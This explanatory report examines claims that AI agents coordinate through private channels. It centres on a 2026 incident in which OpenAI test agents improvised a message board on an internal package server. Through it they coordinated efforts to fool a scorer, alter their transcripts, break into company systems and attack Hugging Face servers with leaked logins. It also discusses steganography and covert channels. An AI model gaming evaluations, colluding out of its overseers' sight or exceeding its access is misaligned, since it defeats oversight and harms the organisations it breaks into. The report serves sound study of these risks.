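# Do AI agents coordinate through private channels? The claims and the evidence

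## What a private channel and coordination mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A developer can start thousands of agents at once, each with its own task, and often intends them to work separately. In 2026, some agents that OpenAI was training and testing left messages for one another anyway, on a software server inside the company and on public wikis.

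The press used the language of conspiracy. In BBC Science Focus, *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) described a "secret chat room" away from "human eyes and control". TMZ's *OpenAI's Rogue Robots Use Websites to Secretly Talk to Each Other* (2026) also called the communication secret, although anyone with a browser could open the websites. Whether these descriptions are right depends on what "private" means and what counts as agents acting together.

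### Agents, runs and their records

A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish. Many runs can use the same model at the same time, just as many people can have the same program open on different computers. The runs share no memory, so information found in one reaches another only if something carries it across.

A thousand agents in a news story may be runs of only a few models. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all of them were runs of two OpenAI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

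Developers usually put each run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other runs and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. Sandboxes are seldom completely sealed. For example, OpenAI let its sandboxes fetch packages from an internal server because coding agents need to install software.

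Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the customer who called it. Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought that rule "quite impractical". A more workable rule was that any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. This rule covers cases such as a server that many sandboxes share.

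The transcript of a run lists the agent's actions and sometimes includes its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The chain of thought is often the only direct evidence of why an agent did something, but outsiders rarely see it.

### Four meanings of "private"

A channel can be private because nobody authorised it. Two employees might pass notes in the comment field of their company's expense system, where the accounts department could read them but nobody had approved that use. In computer security, this is called a *covert channel*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as an "unintended or unauthorized" channel that breaks security policy without exceeding the access its users already have. METR found that agents needed no extra access to post messages on OpenAI's server, because the minimal permissions they needed to install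 packages were enough.

A channel can also be private because nobody in charge noticed it. Whether it counts as unnoticed depends on whose knowledge is considered, and when. OpenAI says that one of its internal teams saw an agent using a message board in late May 2026, but that the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know the board existed. In June, then, someone at the company had noticed the channel, but its leaders had not. People can also notice the messages without recognising a channel. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says that on June 2 a human moderator saw agents' posts on one wiki and cleaned them up as spam.

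A third possible meaning is that outsiders could not reach the channel. A server inside a company's network is private in this sense even if every employee can read it, while a public wiki is not. Who counts as an outsider varies, which is especially confusing in experiments. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave some agents in a group a "secret" channel that the other agents could not read, but the experimenters could read all of it.

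A channel can also be private when outsiders can read the text but its meaning is hidden from them. In *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026), one copy of a model described two words so that a separate copy could tell which was the target. In the paper's illustration, the first letters of one description spell out "TARGET", which most people would miss. Text can also be hard to understand without hiding a message. METR's investigators found many posts on OpenAI's server difficult to interpret without a great deal of context, because the agents wrote about technical work in jargon and dense abbreviations.

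A channel can be secret in one of these senses but not in others. The agents on the wikis were talking "secretly" in the sense that OpenAI had not authorised it, but their messages were on the open web. The public could not see the board on OpenAI's server, but the company owned the machine and could later give METR more than 70,000 messages and files from it. The word "secret" in a headline may be accurate in one sense and still lead readers to believe that all four apply.

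### Provided channels, improvised channels and hidden messages

Developers or experimenters give agents a provided channel. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to others and talk through a "collaboration tool", and says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. Agents make an improvised channel out of something built for another purpose, such as a package server or a wiki's edit page. An improvised channel is a message board if many agents leave messages there that others can find later.

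Most improvised channels use storage. NIST's glossary also defines a *covert storage channel*, in which one party writes to a storage location and another later reads it. The writer and reader need not be running at the same time, so an agent can leave a note, finish its run and still affect a run that starts the next day.

Lampson divided channels slightly differently, into storage, "legitimate" channels such as the bill a program sends to its customer, and "covert" channels, which were never intended to carry information at all. A program could signal covertly to another, for example, by slowing the whole computer down and speeding it up again. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

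Lampson's bill is also an early example of steganography, the technique of hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. The customer gets the bill they expect, and the hidden information is in the amount. Because the message is hidden in the content, agents could use steganography in a channel their developers provided and monitor. The sender and receiver must share a code, but Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that they might settle on one without discussing it, if some choice stands out to both of them. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. Copies of one model seem well placed to find one, because the same things are likely to stand out to each of them.

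### Acting alike and acting together

Two students who hand in the same wrong answer may have learned from the same textbook (similar behaviour) or read the same misleading notice on the classroom wall (shared information). They may also have divided up the work and pooled the results, which might be allowed (coordination), or swapped answers in an exam that forbade it (collusion). A teacher cannot tell which of these happened from the answer sheets alone.

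Language models can behave similarly without coordinating, so this is the first explanation to rule out. A model turns a prompt into probabilities for what to write next and then draws from them. Two runs of one model with the same prompt draw from the same probabilities, so they often produce the same thing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name any example from each of 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a month, with no memory between requests. Two answers from the same model matched 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for answers from two people.

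The match rate expected by chance depends on how likely the agents are to choose each option. Suppose two agents choose independently among four options, and each agent picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Both pick the first option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both pick the same one of the other three with probability 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.03. They therefore match 52% of the time without communicating. If they match 90% of the time when given a channel, an observer can credit only the extra 38 percentage points to the channel. An observer who overlooked the shared preference and assumed that the four options were equally likely would have expected 25% and credited the channel with 65 points.

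Even the 38 points can be attributed to the channel only if nothing else changed. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they would earn a reward only for matching another model, the rate at which copies of one model matched rose from 58% to 72%, still with no channel. When the reward was for giving different answers, the rate fell to 27%. An experimenter who introduces a channel and an instruction to agree at the same time cannot tell which caused a change in the rate.

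Comparisons of free text also need a baseline, because two replies to the same prompt share a language, a topic and a tone even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that replies expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored 0.70 to 0.72 on an automatic measure of similarity. A score of 0.7 on that measure between two agents' messages is therefore weak evidence that the agents are coordinating.

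Shared information is harder to spot because the calculation above treats the two choices as independent, and a common input can make them correlated. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put four separate copies of a model in a group and asked each to choose between taking part and staying out. The group did best when about a third took part. Each prompt also contained a long random identification number that was irrelevant to the task. Two of the models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tended to take part when the number fell in the lowest third of its range.

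When each copy got a different number, the groups did about as well as they would have by choosing independently. When all four copies got the same number, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The copies had exchanged no messages, and on average they took part about as often as before. An investigator who had only those averages would have expected few unanimous groups, found many, and looked for a channel that did not exist. It is safer to compare agents that have a channel with the same agents, given the same inputs, without it.

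Agents can also pick up information that no other agent meant to send. METR notes that agents on OpenAI's package server could see traces of what other agents were installing before any of them began writing messages on purpose.

Agents coordinate when they adjust what they do in response to what other agents do or say. This often makes them less alike. For example, an agent may read that another is already testing an idea and so try a different one, which a count of matching choices would miss. Coordination doesn't always need a channel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists communication and a shared signal among the ways that agents with little experience of one another can coordinate, and adds that systems built from the same base model may find it easier to reason about each other. The models that matched more often when rewarded for it were presumably doing something like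 this. Several more formal measures of coordination exist for experiments without conversation.

Collusion is coordination that gives agents an advantage not intended by their developers or under the rules. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, collusion.wiki's investigation of agents' posts on a German wiki, uses a similar definition. Motwani and colleagues emphasize departure from the rules the designer intended, and reserve "secret collusion" for agents that conceal it with hidden messages. Nakamura and colleagues judge collusion by a measurable outcome, which is how much worse the whole group does than it would have done without the colluders. They also describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in their messages to collude but then often choose ordinary actions. Establishing collusion therefore requires checking what the agents did after sending the messages.

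### What to ask of each case

To judge any report of agents talking in private, it helps to ask who made the channel, who could read it, what changed because of it, and what records exist.

If experimenters made the channel, the results can show how agents use one, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would build one unasked. If agents made it, the next question is whether they broke a restriction or used access they already had. It also helps to distinguish those who could have read the messages from those who did, since a server's owner may have had every message on disk for weeks without opening any.

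The hardest question is usually what the channel changed. An experimenter can run the same agents with and without it. Investigators of an incident rarely have a second set of runs for comparison, so they have to trace individual messages from the agent that wrote them to an agent that read them and then acted differently. Chains of thought help, but they need to be read with some caution. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy, or "another person", the models' written reasoning about that player changed considerably, but their choices hardly changed.

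The available records limit what investigators can establish about private channels and coordination. Posts on a board show what agents wrote, but not who read the posts or why the agents wrote them. The investigators at collusion.wiki had nearly all of the posts from the German wiki but none of the reasoning behind them, which stayed inside OpenAI. METR had the messages from the company's server and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, because OpenAI gave METR's investigators access.

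## The message board OpenAI's agents made in July 2026

The package server that OpenAI's sandboxes shared ran a program called Artifactory. Anything that one agent saved there, another could find.

### From the first note to the wipe of July 6

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first saved a file on the server on April 20, three weeks before the first message. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents it couldn't open. It tried to make the server fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file behind.

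On May 12, a different agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and saved a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents exploring the server found such notes and began leaving their own, using the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

The practice spread over the next six weeks. OpenAI's earliest confirmed case of two-way coordination between agents occurred on a second Artifactory server on June 17. By June 26, agents were also writing messages in the server's property fields, which normally hold details about a stored file. METR's investigators read the transcript of one agent that discovered these messages. They saw no other transcript from before July 6, so almost everything known about the channel's first eight weeks comes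 from OpenAI alone.

Late on July 4, the server failed because of the agents' heavy use. OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and had a new one running early on July 6, without the old messages.

News reports made this sound like a deliberate attempt to stop the messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had cleared the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) described an attempt to curtail the messaging that the agents were persistent enough to get around. OpenAI's technical report suggests that the messages were lost as a side effect of the responders' work to repair a break-in. The leaders in charge didn't know about the board.

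### Folder names as messages

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents assigned to them looked for help or for a way to cheat.

By the next day, some agents had found a new way to leave messages. They requested discussion pages with invented names on a software-hosting site. The pages didn't exist, but the server recorded the names, which other agents could read. This board stayed small, and about five hours later an agent that had no information about it started the much larger board that METR studied.

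That agent later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had been probing the server for useful information when it found that it could create folders in the cache, where the server keeps copies of what agents have downloaded. It made a few folders as a test. Seven hours later, it had decided its task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the same server. It wrote in its chain of thought, "Could communicate via cache names!"

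At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, PHASEONE10841 created a folder called `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The name was the entire message, a request for ideas about a weakness that seemed useless because no other part of the program used ("consumed") its output. OpenAI's timeline puts the first write on the board at 16:01 UTC, seven hours before METR's time for the first message. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted the first test folder as the first write.

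To read the board, an agent only had to list the folders. The usual tool sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, so a name beginning with "zz" appeared first. METR thinks PHASEONE10841 may have copied the prefix from something called "zzhacked" that it saw on the server. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 apparently believed that all these agents had discovered messaging for themselves at the same moment, and did not realise how many had followed its example.

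Fortune's word "persistent" is misleading, because the agents in METR's data were new runs that started on July 7 or later and had no memory of the old board. However, most of them ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that training to June 11. Some of the habit may have carried over through that training.

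### A request and its reply

In one exchange on the board, an agent called 9180 was stuck on a program that decodes image files. It had seen another agent, LIBRAW42535, claim a working attack on what looked like the same software. 9180 created a folder whose name began with `zzASK9180_TO_LIBRAW42535`, described the problem, asked for details, and ended with `REPLY_zzANSWER9180`. The ending gave LIBRAW42535 a name to use for its answer, so that 9180 could find it among thousands of other folders.

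LIBRAW42535 answered with a folder whose name began with `zzANSWER9180_FROM_LIBRAW42535`. The agent explained that its attack was for different software with a similar name. It offered to review 9180's work instead if 9180 sent the exact version of the code and some other details, and it ended with its own reply label.

LIBRAW42535 answered a particular question from 9180 and corrected a mistake in it, so it must have read what 9180 wrote. Two copies of a model would not produce this exchange merely by behaving alike. The two messages don't show whether 9180 accepted the offer or changed what it did as a result.

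Agents often addressed messages to each other by name. METR counted 24,778 such messages, and its strict counting rule probably missed many more.

### Names, files, mailboxes and signatures

The agents had to work out how to identify themselves, send messages longer than a folder name, and find the replies, because no one had designed the board for conversation.

Most agents chose a name based on their task, sometimes adding letters or numbers to distinguish themselves from others on the same task. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in some large project, and learned only on their last visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. They were also unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. Once they had enough transcripts to trace messages to the agents that wrote them, they found that each name usually belonged to one agent.

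Agents began sending files on the morning of July 9. Folder names have a length limit, so the sender turned the file into text, cut the text into numbered pieces and put each piece in the name of a new folder. The recipient then reassembled the pieces. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes this way when a newer agent asked for them. The newer agent had the same task and much more of its working budget left. Many agents wrote scripts to send and collect files automatically.

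On the evening of July 9, an agent called AIC71C complained that the list of folders had grown to 14 megabytes. It created the first mailbox, a folder named `zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET`, and asked another agent to post a result inside, but no agent ever posted anything there.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into the same problem and thought of the same solution. It created `zzINBOX23619E` and asked others to reply there. When it wanted to write to 23619B, an agent that seemed to have the same task, it looked for an inbox for 23619B, found none, and posted in the main list as usual. About five hours after that, 23619B used 23619E's inbox and later had its own.

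METR believes that 23619E invented the mailbox independently. If so, similar agents faced the same overlong list and found the same fix without influencing each other. An inbox for an agent called H3BLOSC appeared about eight hours after 23619E's. Seven minutes later, another agent inspected it, decided to adopt the convention, and made an inbox that later collected 124 entries. This is the earliest case METR found of an agent clearly copying the idea from another.

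Agents could post under each other's names. On the morning of July 13, one agent admitted that it had done so by mistake and set off an action it had not intended. An agent called CDA23 then introduced digital signatures. The sender uses a private key to compute a code for each message, and anyone with the sender's published key can check that the code matches the message and was made with the private key. This proves that several messages came from the same sender, but not who that sender was.

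METR found that by the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. CDA23 had signed 90 of them, and three agents had signed one each. One agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

### Why the published counts differ

News stories and reports give very different figures for the size of the board, mainly because they count different things.

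| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 20 million | Everything in the part of the cache that held the board |
| About 1.2 million | Entries with names that begin with "zz" |
| About 6,000 | Files that agents sent in pieces |
| About 63,000 | Messages that are not files |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files together |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the board between July 8 and July 13 |

Most of the 20 million entries were not messages but largely traces of agents trying to use the server to reach other places. The drop from 1.2 million to 70,000 comes from files that were split across many entries. METR identified 5,855 such files, which took up 1,048,169 entries, or about 179 per file. Counting each piece as a message makes the board look far busier than it was.

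Another figure may come from counting entries. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) noted that, according to reports of a talk by OpenAI staff, the channel had reached "hundreds of thousands of messages" before anyone noticed.

The figure of 63,000 is a little low. METR's tables for July 7 to 13 list 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, and 6,716 results, which add up to 63,363. They also list 3,810 messages for coordinating work, such as asking others to hold off, and 3,115 automatic log entries. With those included, the total is 70,288 messages, plus 5,161 files.

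OpenAI counted the agents separately, by searching the transcripts for the board's address. It found 1,196 runs, of which 1,074 used the internal research model and 122 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public. This count could include agents that read the board without posting. The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

### Was the board secret?

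OpenAI had not authorised the board. At least one agent, on finding it, called it "a covert mailbox among agents" in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's staff could read the messages, and an internal team had noticed the earlier board in late May. Fortune reported that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July, more than a month later. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool also flagged suspicious scanning of the research network on June 27, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as "an improvised message board". The on-call staff did not grasp how much the channel mattered and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

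The July board did go unnoticed for longer. It began on July 8, and the alert that led OpenAI to it came on July 19. The next day, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of chains of thought and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

The public heard about the board on August 5, when OpenAI employees Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton described it at the Black Hat security conference (SC Media, 2026). OpenAI's July posts about the incident had not used the phrase "message board", according to noze.

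The agents made little effort to disguise what they wrote. Most messages were in clipped English, with underscores for spaces and many technical abbreviations. They opened with words like ASK, ANSWER, RESULT or HOLD, and METR could sort most of them by searching for those words. One agent, returning to find that a teammate had stepped in for it, began its message with "thanks_D_takeover". The signatures proved who had written a message but left the text readable. But 28 of the 4,489 files that METR managed to decode were in a format that the encryption program OpenSSL produces.

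The agents also showed little sign of trying to hide the board from people. METR searched the transcripts for agents thinking about how to avoid human attention and found only rare and weak examples, although agents often thought about how to get past automatic checks. METR warns that the search could have missed a few stronger cases. No agent told a human about the cheating and hacking, though between three and six considered it.

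"Unauthorised" is a more accurate word than "secret", because the messages were readable on OpenAI's own server, though for most of the time nobody who understood their importance was looking at them.

### What METR and Redwood Research could see

Much of this account depends on Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August.

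The investigators' evidence became much more complete. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the Hugging Face break-in. They tried to trace a random sample of the board's messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts that contained the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then checked another 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

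This is strong evidence that the final set is nearly complete for the main board between July 7 and July 13. Agents also exchanged some information elsewhere, for example through files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on Artifactory during the incident. METR found the estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

The investigators know much less about anything outside that week. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven agreed questions. The notes from May, the agents' training and events after July 13 were out of scope, and METR did not check what OpenAI has said about them. The claim that staff saw the board in May and June therefore rests on OpenAI's word, though the company had little reason to invent something that reflects badly on it.

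The investigators also couldn't experiment with the internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. So they couldn't rerun the same agents without a message board to see what changed.

The material was also too much for three people to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). The investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One played down a deceptive act partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

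GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. This matters less for counts of messages, names and signatures, which anyone with the data can repeat, than for claims about what the agents were thinking or how well they were organised. Those claims depend much more on which passages the analysis agents picked out and how they summarised them.

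Some readers objected to the terms of the investigation in comments on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove material and refuse to invite the investigators back. That commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI, and wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. A third commenter pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first data proved inadequate.

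METR describes OpenAI's powers over the report as narrower. OpenAI could remove information that was not already public, and its feedback led to corrections and to changes of emphasis and tone. METR took no payment, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. But METR concedes part of the critics' point. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The terms also limit what outsiders can check, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish word for word only 30 of the more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought quoted in the private version.

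## How far the agents on that board worked together

Most of the agents on the board were trying to pass a task that they could not complete as intended. To pass, an agent had to hand in a "flag", a piece of data hidden in its target program, as proof that it had broken in. Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent called c03220 suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Another agent confirmed within four hours that the method worked, according to METR investigator Ajeya Cotra in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*.

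The agents could have handed in these flags and passed. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to expect that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it, and OpenAI says they did so "for no improvement on evaluation score".

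The false belief also changed what agents thought they had to lose. An agent that had already used the shortcut to see its flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find this in its transcript and fail it no matter what it did next.

While trying to get around the scorer, the agents broke into computers at OpenAI and elsewhere, used login details they found online, and learned to make their transcripts show commands they had not run.

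### Who gave out the work

The agent that received PHASEONE10841's notes on July 9 became the board's busiest organiser. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI withheld the rest of its name. It learned from the notes that another agent had already inspected a piece of source code, and it decided not to inspect the code again. This small decision is good evidence of coordination, because a message changed what its reader did.

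PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should delegate work. It sent hundreds of assignments, mostly for three projects: replacing the target programs with versions that agents could break into, learning how the scorer worked, and altering transcripts.

METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other organisers became busier. These figures are rough because METR had to compare counts from two ways of identifying an assignment.

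Agents that took on this work often passed parts of it to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%. Even the low end is a lot for one agent among roughly 1,200. But about nine in ten assignments came from other agents, so PHASEONE[big] was far from controlling the board.

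The agents also did a fair amount of work for one another without being asked. METR looked for free-riding, such as agents persuading others to work on their tasks while giving nothing back, and did not notice any. Explicit trades were rare. In one, an agent offered to watch another's file if the other did the same.

METR believes that the agents together reached several results that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. For example, they built easier versions of many target programs, though METR never saw them get one loaded in place of the original. By July 13, they had found no general way to fool the scorer. METR says it could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

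### Experiments that could end a run

Some experiments needed more than one agent. An agent could not watch its own scorer, because the scorer started only after the agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the agent's run.

An agent called 49903 realised that the board offered a way around this. Before submitting, an agent could set up a "trip-wire", a small program that would send a message to the board when the scorer read the agent's answer. The agent would learn nothing from it, since its run would be over. It would also risk failing the task, because a faulty trip-wire might interfere with the scorer.

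Several agents that were nearly out of budget tried this on July 9. Some set off their own trip-wires by accident and apologised to the board for the false alarm. A few trip-wires worked, but their messages showed only that something had read the flag.

PHASEONE[big] later took up the idea and assigned agents to recruit volunteers. Early on July 11, they recruited a volunteer called URI23816B, and other agents sent it files and corrections for its trip-wire. After it submitted, the board received the beginning of the exact command that ran the scorer. Later agents used that text to aim their own trip-wires more precisely.

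This is probably the clearest case of coordination on the board. Similar agents working separately could not have produced this outcome, because the agent that ran the experiment was no longer there to use its findings.

Other experiments failed. On July 9, some agents tried to find out whether they could make a sandbox reset itself. Agent 62370 urged agent 53927, which had little budget left, to try a method that might permanently crash its run. 53927 agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed concern and warned others on the board not to repeat the test. METR found that 53927's transcript ends right after the experiment.

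The agents used the word "sacrifice" for some of these tests. One agent, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget when others pressed it to submit early for a trip-wire experiment. It worried about giving up its chance but believed it was poisoned, and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR could not determine how that experiment went.

KAM1196A was more reluctant. It had promised to shut down its own target program, which would almost certainly make it fail if the test didn't work, but then it tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A was poisoned and so had nothing to lose, while the test's result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A seems to have given in, though METR isn't certain it went through with the test.

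The volunteers may not have been giving up much. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and several volunteers thought they would fail whatever they did. But when its own turn came, Agent 49903, which had invented the trip-wire, estimated that a more ambitious version would be useful in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% to its own task. It deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting.

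The agents were therefore willing to accept some risk for others, but none of the cases METR describes in detail clearly shows an agent giving up a task it expected to pass. However, poisoned agents did have something to lose, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted their flags.

### Holds, vetoes and bad forecasts

To avoid spoiling each other's work, agents named "owners" for shared resources and posted words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes.

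Sometimes the system worked quite well. One team had agreed that only an agent called B could write a shared file. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. B's teammate D had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule. D looked at how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. B later returned and went back to monitoring.

In another case, an agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered in time, and the agent went ahead. Checking the board took time, so the others had little real chance to object.

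Agents also ignored each other. One posted a HOLD, found that somebody had overwritten its files anyway, and rushed to undo the change before a job ran with the wrong contents. OpenAI quotes a complaint that an agent called OURC817C was blocking a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests". Agents also got in each other's way by mistake, as when one posted under another's name on July 13.

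Agents could also spread mistakes through the board. Sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, and agents tried to predict the next resets. After one wave of resets, OUR057A told a team to prepare for another at a particular time, but it did not come. Later, ARC23991NEW saw two large waves and assumed that the next would follow after the same interval. It warned other agents, including URI23816B, and persuaded some to hurry their plans. The next wave came much later than ARC23991NEW had predicted.

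The mistake about the scorer did the most damage. PHASEONE10841 passed it on to PHASEONE[big] with its notes, and other agents repeated it. The later trip-wires were partly meant to find out whether an agent had passed or failed. If a trip-wire had shown a pass for a flag obtained by the shortcut, the agents might have realised they could stop.

OpenAI described the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which seems fair but seems to slightly overstate the swarm's coherence. Many of the agents cooperated closely in small teams, but the board as a whole had no reliable way to enforce a decision or correct a shared error.

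### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a side project. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of other models' attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether anyone on the board had a login. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found working login details on the public internet and posted them.

Early on July 11, an agent called 38148c got a Hugging Face server to return data it should have kept private. Another agent repeated the method and posted instructions. MARB051 read about it, decided it mattered more than its current project, switched to it, and alerted the others. Hundreds of agents joined within hours.

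METR measured how far the attack spread among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some took part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in total, including those that arrived later.

By the afternoon, most messages on the board were about the attack. JAN183411, the first agent to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, became one of several organisers that assigned agents to different "lanes" of work. At one point it asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy some data. OpenAI quotes another agent reasoning that it had to respect the hold and wait for permission.

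At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the runs shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped. Hugging Face's security team had to carry out an emergency response, but 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says the attack did no major damage to the company's systems or customers.

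The figure of over 90% needs some care because nearly all of these agents ran on the same model, most had impossible tasks, and they were reading the same news at the same time. Agents that similar may well make the same choice without agreeing on anything, as the groups given one identification number did.

But the news they responded to was a message from another agent, and many of them then used what that agent had found. The figure is therefore strong evidence that the board changed what the agents did, but much weaker evidence that they were carrying out a common plan. The lanes and the hold that agents obeyed are better evidence of a common plan, though they cover fewer agents.

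### Why the agents joined

METR's investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 8:00 to 9:00 UTC on July 11, and tag every motive they found in each agent's reasoning.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
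| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment, or a share of divided work | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The tags overlap, averaging nearly four per agent, so the numbers don't show which motive mattered most. When METR's AI picked one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer or getting its code for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and it found these two motives hard to tell apart.

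Only 25 of the 100 had a tag for an assignment or a share of divided work, so most of them apparently joined because they had seen an opportunity on the board, without anyone directing them to it. Only 21 had a tag for helping peers, fewer than the talk of sacrifice might suggest. That figure may understate how much the agents cared about helping, because information about the scorer would be useful to everyone, and an agent would have acted in much the same way whether it wanted the information for itself or for the group.

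Some agents had no clear plan. JAN183411 hoped Hugging Face held hidden records of earlier attempts at its task, and thought even failed attempts could contain something new. Others guessed that part of the scorer might be hosted there. PHASEONE[big] sent agents to look for a route from Hugging Face to the target programs, and seems to have lost interest when they found nothing.

### "Conspiracy" and "stop at nothing"

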